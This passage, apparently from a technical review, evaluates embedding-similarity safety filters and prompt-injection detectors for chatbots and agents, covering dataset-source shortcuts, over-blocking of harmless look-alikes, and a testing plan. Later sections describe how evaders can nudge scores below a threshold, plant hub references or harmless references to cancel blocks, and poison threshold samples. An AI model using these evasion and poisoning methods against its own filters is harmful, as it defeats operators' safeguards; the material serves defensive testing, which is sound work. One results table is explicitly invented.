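The centroid did clearly better with only one model and clearly worse with three. With the Japanese BERT model it did slightly worse here but better on a smaller set of 34 questions. Rzepka and colleagues suggest that the added terms pull a question across the trained boundary but away from the tight cluster around the centroid. That may be true of the Gemma-based embeddings, but the researchers didn't measure how many on-topic questions each filter refused. A filter that refused everything would also score 100%, so a strict threshold could explain the perfect result.

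### When the source gives away the label

In two of these comparisons, a filter could do well by recognising where a text came from. *Reflex-Guard* took all its harmless prompts from one dataset, AlpacaEval, and all its harmful ones from others. Its 800 Bengali prompts were all harmful, so a classifier could learn to flag any prompt in Bengali. Rzepka and colleagues took their on-topic questions from an expert's collection and their off-topic ones from two safety datasets, so the on-topic and off-topic questions may differ in style as well as subject.

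A random split doesn't expose this problem, because the same sources appear on both sides of it. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much it inflates results, using leave-one-dataset-out testing:

1. Set aside one dataset completely.
2. Train the classifier on all the others.
3. Test it on the dataset set aside.
4. Repeat until every dataset has been the test set once.

Fomin assembled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and merged two similar ones for this test. Six of the resulting 17 contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. The main classifier was logistic regression on a language model's hidden states. Ordinary cross-validation, which rotates random parts of the mixed data through the test set, gave much higher AUCs:

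| Language model | Ordinary cross-validation | Leave one dataset out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 0.084 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 0.080 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 0.154 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 0.165 |

Performance varied widely between datasets. With Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier caught 90.8% of the prompts in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench, although both are collections of harmful requests. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. These threshold differences may explain part of the drop in AUC, because Fomin pooled the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers before computing it. A classifier whose scores were all too low would reduce the pooled AUC even if it ranked its own test set well.

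A second classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the Llama hidden states 89.1% of the time. Text embeddings also reflect the source, with an average similarity of 0.635 between texts from the same dataset and 0.545 between texts from different ones. If a similarity filter takes all its references from one dataset, other texts from that dataset may therefore score higher, whether or not they are harmful.

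Fomin tried seven ways to reduce the dependence on source, such as giving small datasets more weight and removing the directions that best identified the dataset. These methods changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points. Removing those directions made results worse, apparently because some of them also helped detect attacks.

The closest this study comes to testing cosine similarity is a rule that measures how far an input's hidden state is from the average malicious and average harmless ones, after rescaling the directions by how much the data vary along them. When each dataset in turn was left out of training and used for testing, this rule was 76.0% accurate, compared with 81.8% for logistic regression. Logistic regression's lead came entirely from two datasets, BIPIA and LLMail, in which attackers hide instructions inside other content, such as emails. On the other 15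 datasets combined, the distance rule was about three percentage points more accurate, largely because it blocked fewer harmless emails. Learned weights seem to help most when only a small part of the text is harmful.

### Over-blocking of harmless look-alikes

Detectors that score well on ordinary test prompts can also wrongly flag harmless texts that resemble attacks. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested prompt-injection detectors on 1,472 such texts, including requests for help with securing a chatbot. They took 872 from public prompt collections and wrote the other 600. Three of the detectors were trained on the same data: logistic regression on weighted word counts, and two fine-tuned language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3. None used cosine similarity.

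Shire and Kim set two targets, an F1 of at least 0.95 on ordinary test prompts and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on look-alikes. They then tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in small steps. No detector met both targets at any of them. The last column of the table gives the lowest rate on public look-alikes at which F1 stayed above 0.95:

| Detector | F1, ordinary prompts | Public look-alikes blocked | Written look-alikes blocked | Lowest possible, public |
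|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% | 24.1% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% | 27.7% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% | 22.6% |

Moving the threshold couldn't help much because most of the mistakes had extreme scores. In one training run, DeBERTa-v3 gave 32.1% of the look-alikes a score of 0.9 or more and 62.8% a score of 0.1 or less. Vocabulary was part of the cause. A simple list of suspicious phrases flagged 22.9% of the look-alikes but only 3.5% of ordinary injections. Instructions such as "act as a" or "imagine you are" also contributed. DeBERTa-v3 blocked 59.1% of the public look-alikes that contained them and 24.7% of those that didn't.

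Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless look-alikes, separate from the test prompts, to the training data. This nearly eliminated false positives on the test look-alikes they had written themselves, where DeBERTa-v3's rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1%. On look-alikes from public sources, its rate barely changed, from 31.4% to 31.0%. DistilBERT's rate on the public look-alikes fell from 46.1% to 39.0%, but that drop could be due to differences between training runs. Varying the number of added examples from 100 to 419 made no clear difference. A builder who writes both the training and the test look-alikes could therefore conclude that over-blocking is fixed when real users would still experience it. Adding look-alikes from the same public sources might have helped more, but Shire and Kim didn't try this.

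Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found a similar pattern in AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as email. They studied classifiers trained on an agent's hidden states to detect whether the agent had just read a prompt injection. They did not test a cosine rule either.

In the usual test, the harmless cases are other moments in the attacked conversations. Attacks tend to arrive at predictable points and make the text longer. As a result, logistic regression on seven numbers, such as the step in the conversation and the length of the latest text, reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 without using the hidden states. The classifier's AUC of 0.97 or more is therefore not enough to show whether it detected the injection.

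Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with two harmless cases: a clean twin, which is the same moment in the same task without the injection, and a look-alike, which has the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice. Across six language models, the median classifier trained in the usual way flagged 80% of clean twins and 98% of look-alikes in applications it had seen during training. These figures fell to 17% and 11% when the researchers added both kinds of case to the training data and switched to logistic regression with stronger regularisation, which keeps the weights small. Changing the classifier alone lowered them only to 59% and 95%, so most of the improvement came from the added examples.

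Each kind of example fixed a different fault. Adding clean twins alone cut the share of twins flagged from 57% to 22%, but the share of look-alikes flagged only from 96% to 89%. Adding the same number of harmless moments from other points in the conversation left 45% of twins flagged, so the examples had to match the attacks closely. The repair carried over only partly to other formats, and the improved classifier still flagged 49% of harmless notices in two attack formats for which it had seen no harmless examples.

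False positives stayed low in new applications, where the classifier flagged 6% of clean twins and 10% of look-alikes. But at the default threshold it caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, while the classifier trained in the usual way caught 95%.

### What is due to cosine and what to narrow data

Narrow data hurts both similarity filters and trained classifiers. Alanova and colleagues' filter and Fomin's logistic regression both did well on the Safe-guard dataset, where the regression was 96.7% accurate without having been trained on any of it. Both methods struggled with the other source the studies share, a pair of related datasets from one publisher. The two studies used different representations and rules, so the prompts probably explain why one source was harder than the other. Similarly, Qiu and Li's fine-tuned cosine method nearly matched a trained classifier on familiar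 datasets but did much worse on new ones.

The cosine rule itself performs poorly when harmful and harmless texts share a topic. In Kadadekar's test of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompts, it did little better than guessing, although logistic regression on the same embeddings partly separated them. Topics vary more in most benchmarks, and topic alone separates many harmful prompts from harmless ones. That may be why the gap between the cosine rule and trained classifiers was only 0.015 in AUC for *Reflex-Guard* and 0.03 in F1 for NVIDIA's detectors.

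Cosine similarity can work well when the comparison controls for topic. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared emails containing injections with clean versions of the same emails, and flagged a pair if its cosine similarity was too low. With all-mpnet-base-v2 fine-tuned on such pairs, this method caught 81.8% of injections at a false-positive rate of 1.7%. Three larger models caught about 94.5%, with false-positive rates between 2.2% and 5.5%.

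These results are of limited use for filtering, because a filter receives an email without a clean version to compare it with. All the test emails also came from the dataset used for fine-tuning. Sekar and colleagues designed their threshold procedure to flag about half of the pairs, and half of the test pairs contained an injection. That setting would be wrong for live traffic, where injections are rare. The study does show that inserting an injection can measurably change an embedding. A similarity filter can miss that change because it compares the email with unrelated attacks.

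A trained classifier is therefore worth trying whenever labelled harmless examples are available, especially if ordinary users discuss the same subjects as attackers. It won't make up for sources missing from the data. No published study seems to have compared a pure similarity filter with logistic regression on the same embeddings and unseen sources, at a threshold set in advance, so builders would have to run the comparison themselves to find out how large the classifier's advantage is on unseen sources.

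### A test plan

**The test needs data grouped by source.** There should be at least five sources, each with both harmful and harmless inputs if possible. Datasets that share an origin, as JailbreakHub and NVIDIA's training data do, should count as one source, and the sources should be checked for near-copies of each other's inputs. If a source has only harmful inputs, harmless ones with a similar length, language and format should be added.

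A simple classifier trained on features unrelated to harm, such as length, language, punctuation and position in a conversation, can reveal shortcuts in the test data. If it reaches an AUC of 0.9, a filter could pass the test without detecting harm, so the harmful and harmless examples need to be matched more closely on those features. A second classifier can be trained to identify the source of harmless inputs from their embeddings. If it succeeds easily, results from a random split are not very trustworthy.

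A test on unseen sources should leave out each source in turn and build everything from the rest, including the reference set, any average or components to remove, the classifier's weights and the threshold. The remaining sources should also determine settings such as how many components to remove or how strongly to penalise large weights. The best way to choose these settings is to leave out a second source, because a random split would favour settings that exploit source-specific features.

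The harmless look-alikes should include inputs that an earlier filter blocked, public prompts on the same subjects and texts written for the purpose. Some should go into the training data and others should be kept for testing, but no author or collection should supply both groups. Look-alikes should be counted separately from ordinary harmless inputs, since they may be rare in live traffic and would distort the overall false-positive rate.

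The threshold should be set before testing, using harmless inputs and the false-positive rate the application can tolerate, and should not change after the test results are seen. At its default threshold of 0.25, *Reflex-Guard* caught none of 60 attacks presented as research or education. Lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught all 60 and blocked none of 2,000 harmless prompts, but that value was chosen after the scores of both groups were known, and the highest harmless score was 0.027. The result therefore doesn't show how the threshold would perform on new attacks or new harmless prompts.

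The procedure for setting the threshold should also be chosen before the test, because it can change which method catches more attacks. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold on the training applications, the improved classifier caught 82% of successful attacks in new applications and the usual one caught 80%. When they set it on each new application's own harmless traffic, the improved classifier caught 74% and the usual one 87%. An operator who will have such traffic before launch should also use it to set the threshold in the test.

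The test should compare raw cosine, corrected cosine and logistic regression on the same embeddings. The corrected cosine should use the same corrections as the live filter, such as removing the average direction from the embeddings and subtracting the similarity to the closest harmless example. All three methods should get the same labelled examples. If logistic regression learns from harmless look-alikes but the corrected cosine has no harmless references, the test compares different data as well as different methods.

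Reporting results separately for each source reveals failures that an average can hide. A measured recall of 50% could be off by about 10 percentage points either way with 100 harmful inputs from a source, and by about 5 with 400.

Here are invented results, averaged over the held-out sources, with thresholds intended to block 1% of harmless inputs:

| Score | Recall, random split | Recall, unseen sources | Harmless blocked, unseen | Look-alikes blocked, unseen |
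|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 62% | 24% | 1.4% | 38% |
| Corrected cosine | 66% | 29% | 1.2% | 33% |
| Logistic regression | 91% | 47% | 2.6% | 21% |

Every method loses between 37 and 44 points of recall on unseen sources, mainly because the data is narrow. The remedy is to collect data from more varied sources. The correction adds five points on unseen sources and uses few enough resources to be worth keeping if the filter still uses cosine.

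Logistic regression's recall on unseen sources is 23 points higher than raw cosine's, but it also blocks nearly twice as many harmless inputs. To measure how much of the lead comes from the method, the builder can raise logistic regression's threshold until it blocks 1.4% of harmless inputs, as raw cosine does. If its recall then falls by 8 points to 39%, the method accounts for 15 points of the lead and the looser threshold for the other 8. This adjustment uses the test labels, so it helps explain the result but doesn't give a threshold for live use.

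With any of the three scores, the filter still blocks at least a fifth of the look-alikes. If many users write such texts, the filter should send its matches to a slower component that reads the whole input instead of refusing them.

Choosing the best of the three scores also makes the sources in the table unsuitable for estimating its performance, because its lead may be partly due to chance. The builder should hold out one more source until the choice is final, and estimate recall and the false-positive rate on that source alone.

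## Testing against people who try to evade the filter

People can rewrite a blocked request and try again, but a test dataset is a fixed list of prompts, even when those prompts are new to the filter. Recall against determined users will therefore usually be lower than recall on a fixed test. For this reason, *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that browse the web, includes an adversary that revises each failed attack.

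In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025), the better filters caught roughly 70% to 100% of published jailbreaks, because many prompts that fooled chatbots still looked harmful. Those rates are a poor guide to how well filters catch prompts written specifically to evade them.

A cosine score is vulnerable to manipulation because it changes gradually with the text. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) contrasts this with a cryptographic hash, a code that changes completely when the text changes slightly. Gradual change lets a filter recognise a reworded attack, but it also lets a person lower the score in small steps or write a text that matches unrelated ones.

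### Attacks on the input and on the reference set

Anyone who can submit text and see whether it passes can attack the filter through its input. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) warns that small changes to a prompt can bring its score just below the threshold while keeping its meaning. The filter should therefore return only its decision, never the score or the matching reference. Attackers can also exploit the weaknesses described earlier, such as dilution and sticky tokens, so windows and cleaning steps also serve as defences.

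To attack the reference set, a person needs a way to add items to it. If staff choose every reference, the attacker needs inside access or has to tamper with a dataset the staff trust. If the filter collects references automatically from user reports, blocked traffic or public forums, anyone who can contribute to those sources has some access to the set.

Under the nearest-example rule, a planted harmful reference can only raise scores, so it can't directly let anything through. It makes the filter block harmless inputs, and recall falls if the operator raises the threshold to stop the complaints. A planted harmless reference is more dangerous because, in a filter that subtracts similarity to the closest harmless reference, it can immediately cancel a correct block. Harmless references therefore need stricter controls.

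Public embedding models make both attacks easier because anyone can run a copy and study its scores without leaving a trace in the operator's logs. Hiding the model's name helps only if the model is unlike the public ones. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) studied deliberately made hubs in systems that search images, sounds and text. They made hubs using public models other than the targets. These hubs ranked first for about 76% of queries on two target models that shared a design with one of the public models, but for below 1% on two dissimilar targets.

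### The margin around a blocked input

Suppose an input has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with its closest reference and the threshold is 0.75. These cosines correspond to angles of 36.9° and 41.4°, so the input is 4.5° inside the blocked region. The size of the change needed to move it out depends on the direction of the change.

In hundreds of dimensions, a random disturbance is almost at a right angle to both the input and the reference. It leaves their dot product at about 0.80 but lengthens the input's vector from 1 to √(1 + d²), where d is the disturbance's length. The cosine falls to 0.75 when

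0.80 / √(1 + d²) = 0.75, so d = 0.37

That disturbance turns the embedding by about 20°, but mostly sideways, so the angle to the reference grows by only 4.5°. When a disturbance is aimed directly away from the reference, the whole turn adds to that angle. The shortest one that reaches the edge has a length of sin 4.5°, or about 0.08.

| Cosine with the reference | Angle inside a 0.75 threshold | Random disturbance needed | Aimed disturbance needed |
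|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0.9° | 0.16 | 0.015 |
| 0.80 | 4.5° | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 15.6° | 0.66 | 0.27 |

Testing with random noise therefore overstates the margin nearly fivefold at 0.80 and more than tenfold at 0.76. Testing with random typos has a similar problem, because the typos aren't chosen for their effect on the score.

*LORE* (2025), a paper on making image encoders more stable, proves a bound that holds even when the direction is unknown. If an embedding moves by at most a fraction f of its length, its cosine with any other vector changes by at most 2f. A drop from 0.80 to 0.75 therefore requires a movement of at least 0.025 of the embedding's length. The exact minimum is 0.08, so the bound is safe but underestimates the movement needed.

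These figures are about vectors, but no sensible text produces some of those vectors, because text changes by whole characters and words. In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, texts optimised to match an ideal vector reached an average cosine of only 0.86 with it, an angle of about 30°, and they did not read as fluent English. This gives a text filter some protection, but less than the 30° suggests, because an evader can aim for any point outside the blocked region rather than one ideal vector. An image filter has less protection of this kind because pixels can change in tiny steps.

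Overlapping references also widen the margin, since an input passes only if it is below the threshold for all of them.

### Deliberately made hubs

Hubs arise naturally, but a person can also make one deliberately. Zhang and colleagues added a single altered image to a collection of 5,000 and searched the collection with 25,000 captions. The altered image was the top result for 21,136 captions, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub.

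The result depends heavily on comparing text with images. When Zhang and colleagues used the same embedding model to search bird photographs with other bird photographs, an artificial hub ranked first for only 5.5% of queries, although it ranked in the top ten for 88%. In the caption search, the correct images had an average cosine similarity of 0.31 with their captions, so a hub with an average of 0.39 could rank above them.

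An item with an average cosine of 0.39 would rarely exceed a filter's fixed threshold of 0.75, but it could exceed the much lower thresholds that suit comparisons between images and text.

A text's average cosine with a filter's traffic can't exceed the length of the traffic's average embedding, which is about √m, where m is the average cosine of random pairs. On the Reddit comments that Liu and Shu measured, this limit is √0.111 = 0.33 for all-mpnet-base-v2 and √0.520 = 0.72 for BGE-base. BGE's limit is higher because its embeddings are more anisotropic, meaning they point in more similar directions. At a threshold of 0.75, one planted reference could therefore block many ordinary inputs on BGE but few on mpnet.

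The same formula applies within a subject. If questions about medicines have an average cosine of 0.60 with one another, a planted reference can have an average cosine of √0.60 ≈ 0.77 with them. The filter would then block many questions about medicines but few about other subjects.

### The Cisco hub detector

Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, describe an open-source scanner from Cisco that looks for made hubs in a search index. In the main tests it ran up to 10,000 sample queries, recorded the 20 nearest items for each and combined several signals in a weighted sum:

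1. **Frequency.** The scanner counts how often each item appears, giving more weight to high ranks and close matches. It subtracts the median count and divides by the median distance from that median. If five items appear in 2%, 2.5%, 3%, 3.5% and 30% of searches, the last one scores 27 / 0.5 = 54. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation it would score only 2, because the hub inflates both.
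2. **Spread.** The scanner groups the queries by subject and computes how evenly an item's appearances are spread over the groups, from 0 for a single group to 1 for a perfectly even spread. Hubs made for all queries scored 0.92 and hubs aimed at one subject scored 0.06.
3. **Stability.** The scanner adds slight noise to the queries and checks whether the item still appears. Optimised hubs changed by less than 4%, while cruder hubs made by averaging embeddings changed by up to 68%.
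4. **Subject and medium, or duplicates.** The abstract gives the fourth signal as a check for items that dominate one subject or attract queries from another medium, such as text queries that find an image. The list of algorithms instead gives a search for near-copies.

It is unclear why the third signal would catch the unstable, averaged hubs, as Habler and colleagues say it does, when the scanner treats stable items as more suspicious.

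The main tests used two image collections of about 5,000 items, each with ten planted hubs. With an alert budget of 0.2%, which means a person reviews the ten most suspicious items, the scanner found nine of the ten hubs. With a budget of 0.4%, or 20 items, it found all ten. On one of the collections, at the smaller budget, frequency alone found eight hubs and frequency plus spread found all ten. The complete set of signals therefore did slightly worse than two of them, though a difference of one hub means little.

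The same 0.2% budget means more work on a larger index, such as 2,000 items in an index of a million. In a scan of a million ordinary web passages, 99.9% scored below 5, while the planted hubs in the earlier tests scored 13 to 17. Habler and colleagues suggest investigating scores above 10. But the planted hubs came from other, smaller collections, so operators should check that cut-off on their own index.

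The scanner has several other limits:

- In a test with ten subject-specific hubs and 15 harmless general ones, the harmless hubs took all ten places on the review list, and recall fell to 0%. Scanning with queries on the targeted subject alone found all ten, but the operator has to know which subject to scan.
- The sample queries have to resemble real ones.
- The frequency signal gets weaker as planted items become common. Over five collections, its average AUC was 1.00 when they made up at most 2% of the items, 0.92 at 10% and 0.82 at 30%.
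- None of the planted hubs was designed to avoid detection.

### What carries over to a filter

The frequency and spread signals also work well for a filter that collects its references automatically. The operator can replace the sample queries with harmless traffic and count only matches above the threshold. A reference that blocks harmless questions about cooking, tax and football is suspicious even if it blocks few questions in total. Scanning each subject separately also helps, because a reference can block one group of users without raising the overall false-positive rate much.

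The ranking results do not carry over directly to filters, because a filter blocks only matches above its similarity threshold. A planted document can also show users false claims, which a filter's references cannot do because nobody sees them.

A filter that uses the nearest-example rule is in one respect more exposed to attack than a search system. An attacker can make the filter block a harmless question by adding a single reference close to it, whereas controlling all ten results of a search takes about ten items.

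### Correcting the uneven distribution

Centring should remove most of the danger from a planted reference that matches everything, because it brings the average embedding close to zero, which limits how similar one reference can be to all inputs on average. It should help less against a reference aimed at one subject, because inputs on the same subject stay close to each other. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested a correction by Bogolin and colleagues, which lowers the scores of items that match many queries in a stored bank. The correction cut the share of captions for which a general hub came first from 85% to 0%. For hubs aimed at a group of related captions, the share fell only from 100% to 95%, because the typical queries in the bank contained little information about any one group.

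The correction might do worse against an attacker who knows about it, because these hubs were not designed to evade it. A faster version of the correction, which used only part of the bank, left the general hub among the first ten results for 45% of captions. A hub added after the last update also gets no correction until the next update. A filter with a few thousand references can avoid this gap by computing each reference's correction before putting the reference into use.

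### Controlling what enters the reference set

The hub check in *When Global Gating Is Enough* tests each new item against sample queries. At a threshold meant to stop 1% of ordinary documents, it caught all the general hubs. Average recall was 91% for hubs written as actual text. But the check also stopped 86% of natural hubs, because how often an item matches queries doesn't show whether someone made it a hub on purpose, so someone has to check where the item came from.

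The check also fails when no single item stands out. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, studied groups of planted documents that were unremarkable one by one. They trained a classifier on every feature available at entry. At a false-positive rate of 1% it caught 4.2% of the attacks, and it flagged legitimate uploads in similar places almost as often (3.8%). They also prove a limit for any such check:

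recall − false-positive rate ≤ D

where D, the total variation distance, measures how distinguishable planted and legitimate uploads are, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. If D is 0.03, a check that flags 1% of legitimate uploads can catch at most 4% of planted ones, however clever it is.

A detector can avoid this limit by using information from outside the upload. Pathak and Sharma also built one that tracks which queries retrieve the new documents. Many users search for a genuine new subject, whereas planted documents are retrieved mostly by queries about their target subject. This detector caught all the attacks at the same false-positive rate, although they expect it to do worse when the target subject is popular.

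A filter's operator can get similar information before any damage occurs by running new references for a week without letting them block anything. If the new references would mainly have blocked harmless questions on one subject, someone should read those references. This delay gives up some of the speed that makes similarity filters attractive, so trusted staff can skip it when they add references in an emergency.

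Automatic collection can go wrong even without an attacker. In the system that *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) examined, an AI judge sometimes marked legitimate actions, such as adding a colleague, as harmful, and the system could then learn rules against them. The paper doesn't measure how often this happened. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a production system in which people confirm newly found threats, which is a sensible precaution. The paper also notes that stored attacks generalise poorly to their variants, so a larger collection won't fully prevent evasion.

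Pairing each harmful pattern with a harmless one may limit the damage from a poisoned memory. *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that stores such pairs, finds the closest ones by cosine similarity and has a language model judge whether they apply. Poisoning the guard's memory changed the share of attacks that succeeded by less than one percentage point. An operator should also track refusals of harmless requests, because a planted harmful reference can cause them.

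The harmless sample used to set the threshold also needs protection from tampering. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that poisoning up to 1% of the texts used to readjust trained classifiers did far less damage than predicted. A threshold set from the highest scores could be more vulnerable. With 50,000 inputs and a target false-positive rate of 0.5%, 250 planted high-scoring inputs would account for all the permitted false positives and push the threshold above every genuine harmless score.

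### A second filter of another kind

A second filter helps most if it examines something the user controls less. *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to semantic caches, which save computation by reusing an old answer when a new question has a similar embedding. An attacker can plant a question that matches other people's questions, so that they get the wrong answer. LaCache therefore also compares the first 20 or so tokens of the stored answer with those a model would give to the new question. This cut attackers' successful matches to nearly zero and kept over 90% of the legitimate ones.

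Liang and colleagues prove a guarantee that assumes the planted answer differs in meaning from the correct one and that its opening reflects the rest. The guarantee doesn't transfer to a safety filter, which has no correct answer for comparison. The principle of checking the answer still applies, because a disguised request is useful to its author only if the chatbot's answer is harmful, and a separate classifier can check for that.

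Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, reports a small test in which a system's other filters caught attacks that one detector missed. That detector caught all 20 attacks at first, but none after Munirathinam adapted them to its known weakness. The full system still caught all 20, and it caught 14 with its trained classifier switched off. Because the attacks were aimed at a single detector, the test doesn't show how the system would perform against someone who targets all of it.

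Munirathinam's system also keeps a running average, weighted towards recent inputs, of how often each source scores just below the threshold. If a source does so too often, the system temporarily lowers the threshold for that source. In a test with a threshold of 0.70, ten inputs from one source passed with scores of 0.65. The system then blocked an input from that source at 0.63, though another source could still pass with the same score. This method can't detect testing done on a private copy of the embedding model, and it may penalise people whose jobs involve sensitive subjects.

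Each added filter brings its own mistakes. If two filters each block 1% of harmless inputs, and either one can block an input on its own, together they block between 1% and 2%.

### Certified robustness

A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to an input can alter the decision. For text, *AdaptDel* (2025) defines permitted changes by edit distance, the smallest number of deletions, insertions and substitutions that turn one text into another.

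One method classifies many copies of the input, each with randomly chosen tokens deleted, and takes a vote. Let p be the share of copies classed as harmful and q the chance of deleting each token. If someone substitutes r tokens, a copy can change only if at least one of the substitutes survives. All r disappear with probability qʳ, so the new share p′ satisfies a bound that *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) sets out:

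p − (1 − qʳ) ≤ p′ ≤ p + (1 − qʳ)

With p = 0.95 and q = 0.9, five substitutions can lower the share of copies classed as harmful to 0.54 at worst. That is still a majority, so the text remains classed as harmful. Six could lower the share to 0.48, so that result is no longer guaranteed. Even this limited guarantee requires a classifier that works when nine in ten tokens are missing, and a similarity filter would have to embed every copy.

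Measured guarantees that edits won't change a text classifier's output are weak. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025), a news classifier was 74.8% accurate, but the method could certify only 38.8% of articles against one character edit and 13.9% against two. Rewording a request takes many more edits than that.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes certifying a cosine decision against a fixed list of edits. The method measures the squared distance that each edit moves the embedding, then subtracts the largest distance for a meaning-preserving edit from the smallest for a meaning-changing edit. If a paraphrase has a cosine of 0.90 with the original and a negation has 0.96, the squared distances (2 − 2 cos) are 0.20 and 0.08. The gap is −0.12, so the paraphrase moves the embedding further than the negation does. This is a useful regression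 test after an update, but an evader can choose an edit that isn't on the list.

### Whether trained classifiers share the exposure

A trained classifier that receives only the embedding is vulnerable to many of the same evasions as a cosine similarity filter. It has to give the same score to any two texts with the same embedding, so it can't recover anything that the embedding model lost. That is why the classifiers in *Reflex-Guard* needed encoded prompts to be decoded first.

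The margin calculation also applies to logistic regression, whose rule has the same form as a cosine rule with one reference. Training can place the boundary further from typical harmful inputs, but a much smaller change can still cross it when aimed along the weights than when chosen at random. A classifier that retrains on collected examples can also learn from ones an attacker planted, although a single example usually influences it less than it would as a stored reference.

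Evidence on other defences gives no reason to expect training alone to solve the problem. Munirathinam cites two studies in which informed attackers succeeded more than half the time against eight defences and more than 90% of the time against twelve others. Logistic regression on the same embeddings may be a better first filter than cosine similarity, but it is a weak second filter, because a text whose embedding has moved far enough to escape one may well escape the other.

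### An evasion test

The builder can measure this exposure with a controlled test:

1. Recruit testers who didn't build the filter. Give one group the access of an ordinary user and tell another group which embedding model the filter uses.
2. Give them requests that the filter blocks and a fixed number of attempts, such as 20 per request.
3. Have someone else confirm that each text that passes still asks for the same thing. Otherwise the test counts harmless rewrites as evasions.
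4. Report recall after one, five and 20 attempts, at the live threshold and with all other filters switched on and then off.
5. If the filter collects references automatically, submit wrongly labelled examples to an isolated copy through the normal route. Count the harmless inputs it newly blocks and the harmful ones it newly lets through.

Suppose the filter catches 80% of requests on the first attempt, 55% after five attempts and 30% after 20. Careless users would face the 80% rate, but patient users could bring it down to 30% by continuing to try. If a second filter that checks the chatbot's answers raises that 30% to 75%, it improves detection far more than adjusting the cosine threshold is likely to.

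The builder should also list the scores of the harmful inputs that the filter caught. If most are within 0.05 of the threshold, small deliberate changes could get them past the filter, even if it did well in every test with random noise.
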